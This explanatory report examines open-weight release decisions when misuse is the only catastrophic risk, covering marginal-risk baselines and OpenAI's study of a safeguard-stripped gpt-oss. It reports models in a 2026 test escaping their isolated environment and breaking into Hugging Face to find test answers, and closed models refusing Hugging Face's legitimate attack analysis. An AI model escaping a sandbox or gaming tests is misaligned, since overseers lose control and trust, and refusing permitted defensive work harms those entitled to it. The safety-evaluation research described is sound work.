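# Deciding whether to release AI model weights when misuse is the only catastrophic risk

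## The release decision once misalignment is set aside

A large AI model is, for most purposes, its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has put the weights online for anyone to download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call such models open source, which usually overstates how open they are. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private, and that Meta's licences also restrict what people may do with Llama.

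Publishing weights lets a university or a small firm build on a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. It also gives the model to anyone who wants help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, and the developer cannot take it back. Much of the debate about advanced AI mixes this worry with misalignment, the problem that a model might pursue aims which neither its developer nor its users intended. If misalignment poses no danger, because someone has solved it or because it never arises, deliberate misuse is the only remaining catastrophic risk, but the developer still has to decide who gets the finished model.

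### From internal use to full publication

Developers have more options than fully open or fully closed release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects the open-or-closed framing in its title. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts releases into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, has similar levels.

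The most closed option is for a company to keep the model for its own staff. A more open option is to run the model on its own servers and let outsiders send requests, either through an application such as a chatbot or through an API, which lets other people's software query the model directly. The weights stay with the company, so it can enforce rules, monitor how people use the model and close accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this idea, known as structured access, to the researcher Shevlane. A company can also restrict the service to users it has checked. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that the US developer Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a cybersecurity model it offered to a small group of organisations so that they could defend themselves.

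Giving the weights only to vetted users provides limited control, because a researcher who has the file can send it to a colleague. Solaiman considers gated downloads unreliable for this reason, though still a barrier of some kind.

Staged release spreads access over time. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms between releases. Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion. It opened a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. The last option is full publication, with or without the data and code.

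In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) places the critical boundary at the public release of the weights. After that, the developer can no longer update its filters, revoke access or shut down the whole system, whatever it learns about the model.

### What a download changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) names five properties that distinguish models with published weights from closed ones, and derives both the benefits and the risks of openness from those properties.

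Releasing a model's weights gives more people access to it, and the developer can hardly enforce rules about who they are. Kapoor and his co-authors cite Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in March 2023 as a demonstration. Some people still can't use the model because they lack the expertise or can't afford the hardware. Those who can use it can also customise it by compressing it, pruning it, or fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. Users can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital can use it without sending patients' records to an outside company.

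The other two concern what the developer can no longer do. First, it cannot rescind access. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but a determined one only needs to find somebody who kept a copy. Second, it cannot monitor or moderate use, because it does not see what users ask the model. A cloud company that hosts the model may be able to help with that, but nobody can when the model runs on a private computer.

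Some of these differences are only of degree. For example, some companies sell fine-tuning as a service on their closed models, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that customers can weaken safeguards that way too. The inability to recall published weights matters most here, because a company that notices this happening can withdraw its service.

### A person supplies the intent

Setting misalignment aside means assuming that in every catastrophe under consideration, a person chose the harmful goal and used the model to pursue it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines misuse as an AI system assisting a human actor in causing harm. Misuse includes cases where the model does nearly all the work. For example, a criminal might order an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools) to rob a bank, and the agent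 might find the security flaws, write the attack code and move the money without further help.

Assuming there is no misalignment also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests. A model with no aims of its own does what its holder asks. If the holder has trained out its refusals, it will help with a pathogen as readily as with harmless tasks.

OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the company was measuring the models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then got into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's staff had asked for attacks inside the test, but no person chose Hugging Face as a target. Because the break-in had no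 human attacker, it falls outside the assumption that misuse is the only catastrophic risk. It is still evidence of what the models can do, and a hacker who had such a model could order the same kind of attack.

With a person at the start of every case, the risk takes a simple form:

expected harm = people who would try × chance that each succeeds with the model × damage per success

In symbols, E[H] = N × P × h. Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to each kind of attack, with N as the number of attempts per year, and add up the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also bases its estimate on the expected number of attempts and the damage per success.

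Some invented figures make the arithmetic concrete. If 40 people a year would attempt some attack, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of success, and a success kills 10,000, the expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year. A release that doubles both the number who try and their chance of success raises the toll to 8,000. Only the extra 6,000 count against the release. (Deciding what people could have done without it is a hard problem in its own right.)

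Most of the difficulty is in estimating P. An attack usually consists of several steps, all of which have to work, so Anterola and colleagues multiply together the chances that each step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Five steps at 50 per cent each give about a 3 per cent chance of success. If a model lifts every step to 70 per cent, the chance rises to about 17 per cent, so modest help at every step makes success more than five times as likely. But if one step stays at 1 per cent because the model doesn't help with it, the whole attack has at most a 1 per cent chance. Meta mentions restricted materials and laboratory facilities as barriers of this sort.

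N also includes different kinds of attackers. Meta distinguishes states from other attackers, and low-skill from high-skill people. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an attacker, including technical sophistication, money and time. With the same downloaded file, a funded group with its own machine-learning engineer is much more likely to succeed than a bored teenager who gives up at the first refusal, so an average over the two would be inaccurate for both.

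Anterola and colleagues multiply AI-enabled harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for a public API, lower for vetted access, and can be higher for open weights, because people can copy the model, strip its safeguards and build it into automated attack tools. The team acknowledges that these values are guesses. The direction of the effect seems easier to defend than its size, since broader access raises N, while customisation and the lack of monitoring raise P. Because nobody can recall the weights, the harm recurs each year for as long as attackers find the model useful.

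### What the assumption changes

Meta writes in its framework that cyber and biological catastrophes are more likely to come about through adversarial use of models it has deployed, whether open or closed. It adds that loss of control, its term for people losing the ability to direct or shut down an AI system, may be about equally likely under any type of deployment, including use only inside the company.

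If that is right, misalignment adds about the same amount of risk to every option. For example, it might add 10 units whatever the developer does, while misuse adds 2 units behind a guarded service and 6 with open weights. The totals are then 12 and 16, so publishing the weights raises the risk by a third. Without misalignment, the totals are 2 and 6, so publishing triples the risk, and the choice between open and closed accounts for a far larger share of it.

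The gap is still 4 units, though, and the options rank in the same order. The assumption can make publication easier for a developer with a fixed ceiling on total risk. If the ceiling is 8 units, both options are now acceptable, whereas neither was before.

Meta's claim is a judgement based on threat modelling rather than a measurement, and there is some reason to doubt it. Bengio and colleagues observe that firms that build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, possibly including an ability to evade monitoring, and that the original developer cannot make them install a fix. A misaligned model would therefore be harder to correct once its weights were public. If this is right, the risk from misalignment differs between release options, and setting it aside removes one of the arguments against publishing the weights.

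Setting misalignment aside also weakens one argument for releasing weights. Kapoor and colleagues describe weights as essential for several kinds of research on safety, security and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts safety research among the benefits of open models. Part of that research aims to find and correct misalignment, and it is less valuable if there is none to find. Research on safeguards that survive tampering keeps its value because it directly addresses misuse. An advocate of open weights who relied mainly on alignment research therefore loses much of the argument, but arguments from privacy or competition are unaffected.

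Capability tests also become somewhat easier to trust. Meta's list of loss-of-control problems includes a model that detects an evaluation and changes its behaviour accordingly. Without misalignment, a low score cannot mean that the model was hiding an ability for purposes of its own, though it may still mean that the testers did not try hard enough to bring the ability out.

### Why the assumption does not settle the matter for closure

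Even when misuse is the only danger, keeping a model's weights closed does not reduce N to zero, because some attackers are ordinary customers who talk their way past the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues roughly calculate that a model that can sometimes complete a network intrusion from start to finish already adds more than $1 billion a year in expected harm through a public API. In their online summary of *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safer, and ask analysts to examine how good the defences around a closed model are.

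The model's owner might also misuse it. A company's leaders, or an employee with the right permissions, may be able to use the model without refusals or outside monitoring. N is tiny for this group, but P may be higher than for anyone else. Meta lists internal use as one way a model could contribute to a chemical or biological catastrophe before full release. The *Singapore Consensus* raises the related worry that some models would concentrate a great deal of power if they stayed closed.

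Withholding a model's weights may not stop states from misusing it, because a state can be a customer of the company or have authority over it. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The model was available to the public, but its weights were not.

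Weights that a developer keeps closed could still be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could do anything that a downloader of open weights can, including remove safeguards, and the stolen model would on average be stronger than an openly released one. Defenders and independent researchers would gain nothing from the theft and might not learn of it.

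A model whose weights are guarded therefore still carries some expected harm from a small number of people, some of them very capable. Releasing the weights gives access to many more people. Most of them are harmless, and most of the others are not competent enough to do much damage. The added harm depends on how many of these people want to do harm on a large scale and on what the model gives them that they could not get elsewhere.

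## Measuring marginal risk and choosing the baseline

In October 2023, researchers at MIT published a study of what a would-be bioterrorist could learn from an open model. They concluded that preventing mass harm would require keeping model weights from spreading. But they did not check how much of that information a person could have found with a search engine, and Kapoor and colleagues describe the study as a cautionary tale. RAND, a US research institute, and OpenAI each made that comparison later, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet.

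Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do. To estimate it, an analyst has to choose a baseline, the tools attackers would have without the release. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data on their absolute probability, but a tester can compare two tools side by side.

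### Six steps for analysing a threat

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modelling in computer security. They published it in February 2024, while a US agency, the NTIA, was preparing its own report on open weights. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
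4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In the formula E[H] = N × P × h, the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences determine the values of N, P and h before the release. Evidence of added risk shows how much the release changes those values, and the ease of defence determines how far people can then reduce them.

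### A novice with a pathogen

The threat in the MIT study was an untrained person obtaining or making a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The existing risk is what that person could do with the internet and a library. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says an attacker has to get the materials, then design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, facing technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

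Some existing defences work at particular points on that path. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests (gene synthesis screening). Kapoor and colleagues criticise the MIT study for leaving out controls on raw materials and on benchtop DNA synthesisers. The study did mention that few researchers can assemble an influenza virus and that many people have some immunity to historical pathogens.

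In early 2024 the evidence of added risk was weak. Kapoor and colleagues cite the two comparisons with web search and an argument that information may not be an attacker's main obstacle. Models have improved a lot since then. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Zhang reports that in an August 2025 OpenAI test of tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

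Those results weaken the argument that a model only repeats what is on Wikipedia, because an encyclopedia doesn't give the kind of help needed to troubleshoot a failed experiment. But they don't measure P. Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on the way to an attack, and says that the end-to-end risk is really hard to test.

Guerra's team proposes new defences that would make misuse harder at every stage. These would control access to dangerous information, keep attackers from getting DNA and RNA, detect misuse early, and respond to and trace attacks quickly enough to deter people from trying. Publishing weights undermines much of the control over information, but screening a DNA order works the same way whichever model the customer used.

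The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. It could change if the attacker is a funded group rather than a novice, or if somebody can fine-tune a model on biological data until it helps with new pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues note that the MIT study did not examine such fine-tuning or whether the internet would have helped the attacker just as much.

### An attacker looking for software flaws

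For cyberattacks, Kapoor and colleagues analyzed automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states. Before language models, they already had good tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing how to break into systems. Defenders have to worry about every flaw because an attacker needs only one that works.

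Defenders can run the same tools first and fix what they find. They also build systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything. Some companies pay outsiders who report flaws.

In 2024 the team knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this purpose. The team showed a piece of code with a known security flaw to ChatGPT, a closed service, and to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and both identified the flaw. Monitoring the closed service might not have helped much, because security engineers ask the same questions as criminals and the company would struggle to tell them apart. Defenders were also starting to use language models, for example to extend the fuzzing tool OSS-Fuzz. The team concluded that the marginal risk was low.

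That conclusion rested on the team's stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improvements in models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

The evidence on attacks has since changed. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals who were preparing to attack many targets through a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. Google had high confidence that they had developed the attack with AI assistance. RUSI adds that most documented criminal activity so far has used closed models, which suggests that much of the harm does not depend on open weights.

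That record has a selection effect, though, because misuse of closed models is easier to detect. Anthropic discovered that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes that discovery partly to the company running the models itself. A shortage of reported cases involving open models is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

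An analyst who counts only attackers' gains from open weights can miss the benefits to defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, closed models including Claude Opus refused to help its staff analyze the attack because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. CBS News reports that the company used open-weight models instead.

### How earlier studies scored

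Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to score seven earlier studies of misuse, one for each of seven kinds of harm. They judged only one complete, an analysis of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. Among the other six, the MIT study described its threat clearly but did not explain how a lone attacker would fare without language models, and made no comparison with the internet or with closed models whose safeguards someone had bypassed. A study by Seger and others, scored for its treatment of cyberattacks, discussed malware in very broad terms without naming the likely attackers or saying how common such attacks already were.

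A study with an incomplete score does not, on its own, demonstrate that open models add risk, though Kapoor and colleagues note that its conclusion may still be right. When they applied the framework to fake sexual images of real people, however, they found considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences.

The scores describe work published by early 2024, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

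People draw different lessons from missing evidence. In the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, a co-author of the paper welcomes the framework as a way to ground the debate in "today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios". Kapoor and colleagues are more cautious in their online summary, warning that minimal marginal risk today does not rule out risk later, as assumptions change. The disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof. Weak evidence favours release if critics must show harm before a developer holds back, but it favours waiting if the developer must first show safety. There is some reason to put the burden on the developer, since nobody can reverse a release.

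### One model, three answers

Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose an attacker has a 1.0 per cent chance of success with web search, 1.2 per cent with a guarded closed model, 1.5 per cent with the best existing open model and 1.8 per cent with a new open model. The table uses the earlier figures of 40 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success. All the figures are invented.

| Baseline | Chance without the release | Added by the new model | Extra expected deaths a year |
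|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, no AI | 1.0% | 0.8 points | 3,200 |
| Guarded closed model | 1.2% | 0.6 points | 2,400 |
| Best existing open model | 1.5% | 0.3 points | 1,200 |

A developer could honestly report any of these results, or describe the smallest as a 20 per cent increase, which is hard to interpret without knowing the starting point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends reporting risk in absolute terms because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

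**No AI.** *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a baseline where attackers get no significant benefit from AI, then estimates how much risk is added when every attacker uses it fully. Its companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), bases the starting numbers on how often similar attacks have happened, case studies and incident reports, and the judgement of experts who review each scenario. In the example, this baseline gives 0.8 points, which is a good measure of how much risk AI as a whole has added. But 0.5 of those points were there before the new model, and its developer didn't cause them.

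**A guarded closed model** is a natural baseline for a developer deciding whether to publish a model or offer it through an API. The 1.2 per cent has to account for both people bypassing the safeguards and the chance that the company catches them. This figure can change, because the provider can improve the safeguards or, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, quickly withdraw the model. If better safeguards later cut it to 1.05 per cent, the gap would grow from 0.6 to 0.75 percentage points, and the open model's developer could do nothing to narrow it.

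**Existing open models.** In 2025, Microsoft's rules included currently available open-weight models among the tools for comparison, and OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* compared the company's gpt-oss with other open models before its release. This baseline comes closest to what a determined attacker would use instead. Both models should be compared with their safeguards removed, because a determined attacker would remove them.

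Even then, the best existing model may not be the one attackers would have used. Williams and colleagues write that a second risky model of equal ability adds no misuse risk only if attackers know about the first one, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Suppose half of the attackers in the example have never heard of the existing open model and would rely on web search. The average chance of success without the release is then 1.25 per cent. If the new model is famous enough for all the attackers to use it, it adds 0.55 percentage points instead of 0.3.

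**Open models expected soon.** A developer might argue that a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months anyway. If so, the developer's release adds 0.3 points for only half a year, or 600 expected deaths, rather than 1,200 every year. This argument depends on a forecast of what rivals will do, and if the rival delays or decides not to publish, the added harm continues beyond six months. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also warns that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

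The most useful baseline for judging what a single release changes is what attackers would use without it, usually some mix of existing open models, closed models and web search. The no-AI baseline is better for judging how dangerous the whole situation has become. Many disputes come from using the baseline for one question to answer the other.

### A baseline that rises with every release

The main objection to comparing new models with existing ones is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a developer may publish a model if it raises the risk by no more than 10 per cent over what is already available. If ten models come out in turn and each raises the risk by 5 per cent, they all pass, but together they raise it by about 63 per cent (1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63). An attacker who began with a 1.0 per cent chance of success now has a 1.63 per cent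 chance. After fifteen such releases, all within the rule, the chance would have more than doubled.

Several groups have made this objection. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, where small increases in risk lead people to release an unacceptably dangerous technology without noticing. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers used the two inconsistently, and they worry about a shift towards the baseline that includes AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* rejects any policy that judges an open-weight release only by comparison with the previous one.

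The risk does not have to increase. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also says that better defences can keep marginal risk low while models improve. If defenders cut the risk by 5 per cent after each of the ten releases, it would end slightly below where it started. The objection's arithmetic assumes that defenders do nothing or fall behind.

A similar problem can arise much faster when companies base their safeguards on comparisons with one another. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's 2025 framework treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that model. Read literally, this means that neither of two equally dangerous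 models might count as critical, because the same catastrophe could happen with the other. Williams and colleagues say, however, that it was unclear how Meta applied the test.

OpenAI's version came with more conditions. The company said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The clause may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework.

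Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably check such conditions. A company needs to know how capable a rival's model is, but Anthropic was unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold when it released the model. The company also needs to know the rival's safeguards, some of which may be secret. Competitive pressure gives it a reason to overestimate the rival's capabilities and underestimate the rival's safeguards. In the worst case, a single careless developer sets the standard for everyone. The team notes that an airline would have trouble persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had a worse record of passenger deaths.

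If the baseline model is open, outsiders can test it, which mostly removes the problem of secret safeguards. But developers still judge their own releases. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI assessed gpt-oss against a changing baseline, under its own rules and without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

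### Whether a developer answers only for what it changes

The usual reply is that a developer is responsible for the difference its own act makes. If an equally capable open model is already on thousands of computers, refusing to publish another one does not remove it. Anthropic made a similar argument about safeguards in its 2025 policy, saying that the added risk attributable to it would be small if another company had already crossed the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and colleagues draw a parallel with biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus that several others already study adds relatively little risk, but work on a new pathogen creates a new risk. They also point out that, unlike frontier AI, biosecurity research is strictly regulated.

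For open weights, the reply has some merit because the existing model can't be withdrawn. It is weaker when several developers release models at about the same time. Suppose two companies each have a model that would raise the attacker's chance from 1.5 to 1.8 per cent, and both plan to publish on the same day. Each correctly says that its own release changes nothing, given the other's. Together the releases add 0.3 percentage points, but by this reasoning neither company is responsible for any of the increase.

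Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure at that mine. Some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable, because otherwise none of them would have to protect the worker.

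*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the moral case more bluntly. It accepts that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that most people would accept it from someone who puts everyone's lives at risk. The post also calls the reasoning anti-cooperative, because developers should agree not to build unacceptably risky systems, and a norm of comparing themselves with each other makes such an agreement harder to reach. It criticizes the norm more than any individual company that follows it.

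So the reply is reasonable for a late release that truly duplicates an old one. It is much weaker for a frontier developer, whose model raises the baseline that everyone else will use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open releases that exceed the best closed models.

### Fixed dates, shared limits and ceilings

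One remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. Alaga and Chen give 2023-level technology as an example of a baseline without modern AI. If the 10 per cent limit is measured from that date, the first of the ten releases passes at 5 per cent and the second narrowly fails at 10.25 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says this approach offers consistency and clear benchmarks, but warns that fixed standards could handicap a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards. Another drawback is that, in the earlier example, an exact equal of the best existing open model would count as adding 0.5 points, even though its release might change almost nothing.

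A cumulative limit avoids that. The risk added by each release counts towards an agreed total, and further releases stop once that total is reached, so a true duplicate uses up none of the allowance. The limit has to cover all developers together. If ten companies each had their own 10 per cent allowance and used it, the increases would compound to 159 per cent. Somebody would have to keep a common account and decide who may use the remaining allowance, or it would go to whoever published first. Williams and colleagues consider a gradual build-up of risk especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total. Alaga and Chen make a less formal proposal, asking developers to say which baseline they use, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

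The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* argues for setting the tolerable level of risk first and judging marginal risk against it. If the absolute ceiling in the example is 1.7 per cent, the existing open model, at 1.5 per cent, is acceptable and the new one, at 1.8 per cent, is not, whichever baseline its developer prefers. This approach is closer to normal practice in other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that established standards usually rest on explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable, while AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. However, a ceiling requires an estimate of total risk, which marginal comparisons were meant to avoid.

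A ceiling and a marginal comparison work better together than alone. The comparison shows whether withholding a model would achieve anything, and the ceiling keeps a long series of small increases from going unnoticed. They conflict when the existing risk is already above the ceiling. If existing open models gave attackers a 1.9 per cent chance, withholding a model that gives 1.8 would not bring the figure down to 1.7. Only better defences, such as screening DNA orders or fixing software flaws faster, could do that, and the developer of the next model may have little control over them.

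## Testing the model an attacker could make from the weights

A ceiling and a marginal comparison both require an estimate of how much a new model would help an attacker. Developers of open models have often reported a refusal rate instead, the share of unsafe requests that the model declines. OpenAI cites reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples and points out that the refusal rate is measured on the published version, but a determined attacker may use a modified one.

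The published model and the version an attacker could make from it can score very differently. On a set of questions about the stages of a biological attack, the published version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply with unsafe requests. The copy refused almost nothing and kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With further training in biology, it scored above 20 per cent, OpenAI's approximate score for human experts, on the same questions the published version had refused.

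Someone who runs the weights privately also avoids the filters that a closed service puts around its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users will likely lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, so the concern is highly motivated attackers.

Refusal rates can be misleading even when nobody has changed the model. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a security flaw.

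An evaluator should therefore test the strongest version that an attacker could make from the weights. If b is the attacker's budget, the quantity of interest is:

C*(b) = the highest score of any modified version that costs at most b to make

Evaluators cannot try every modification, so the best score they find is a lower bound on C*(b). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment of open weights requires analysing the harm possible after malicious fine-tuning, but that it is still unclear how to estimate this rigorously.

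### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025, along with a study of what an attacker could make from the larger one. The study later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The team imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker couldn't have built a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on an existing one.

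The main method was reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. One stage rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. For biology, the team also trained the model on relevant data while it browsed the web. For cybersecurity, the model practised on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises where a hacker breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. The team did not try to maximise a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was not close to the company's threshold for it.

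The team compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the modified gpt-oss scored below o3, it was presumably below High too. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who had got around its safeguards.

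OpenAI's four main biology tests gave these results:

| Test | Expert mark | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Above | Below | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple choice) | 63% or 80% | Between the two marks | One point above | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
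| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench, finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Significantly above |

The result can depend on which expert score the models are compared with. On the tacit-knowledge test, all the models scored above 63 per cent, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile of the PhD group, but none scored above 80 per cent, the score that the experts' most common answers would have earned.

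SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more biology tests. On average the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI had not given the other open models the same malicious training, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them, and with it the risk added by the release.

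The cyber training achieved less. On professional-level challenges, the modified model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the modified model scored three percentage points below o3. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals did not improve the results, and web browsing found useful information only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

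An attacker can also keep trying. The team estimated the effect with this formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason. For example, if p is 10 per cent, twelve independent attempts (α = 1) give a 72 per cent chance of success. If α is 0.5, the chance is only 31 per cent. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent on the professional challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws might make that many attempts, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably wouldn't.

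### The outside reviewers and the release

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent. For instance, it added training data on debugging laboratory protocols and a new test of that skill. It declined the other three urgent ones, which were to use stronger agent software in all the tests, to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, and to run an extra comparison of refusals in open and closed models.

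METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for counting a model as High. METR (2025) explains that o3 had already beaten the expert marks on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so ProtocolQA seemed especially important to that decision. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. This weakens the study's main comparison, because a score below o3's is reassuring only if o3 was comfortably below the threshold, and outsiders could not check that.

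The review was also narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account of the review. METR says this approval process did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request.

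OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI said in its announcement that the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. In the conference version, OpenAI instead writes that the results led the team to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

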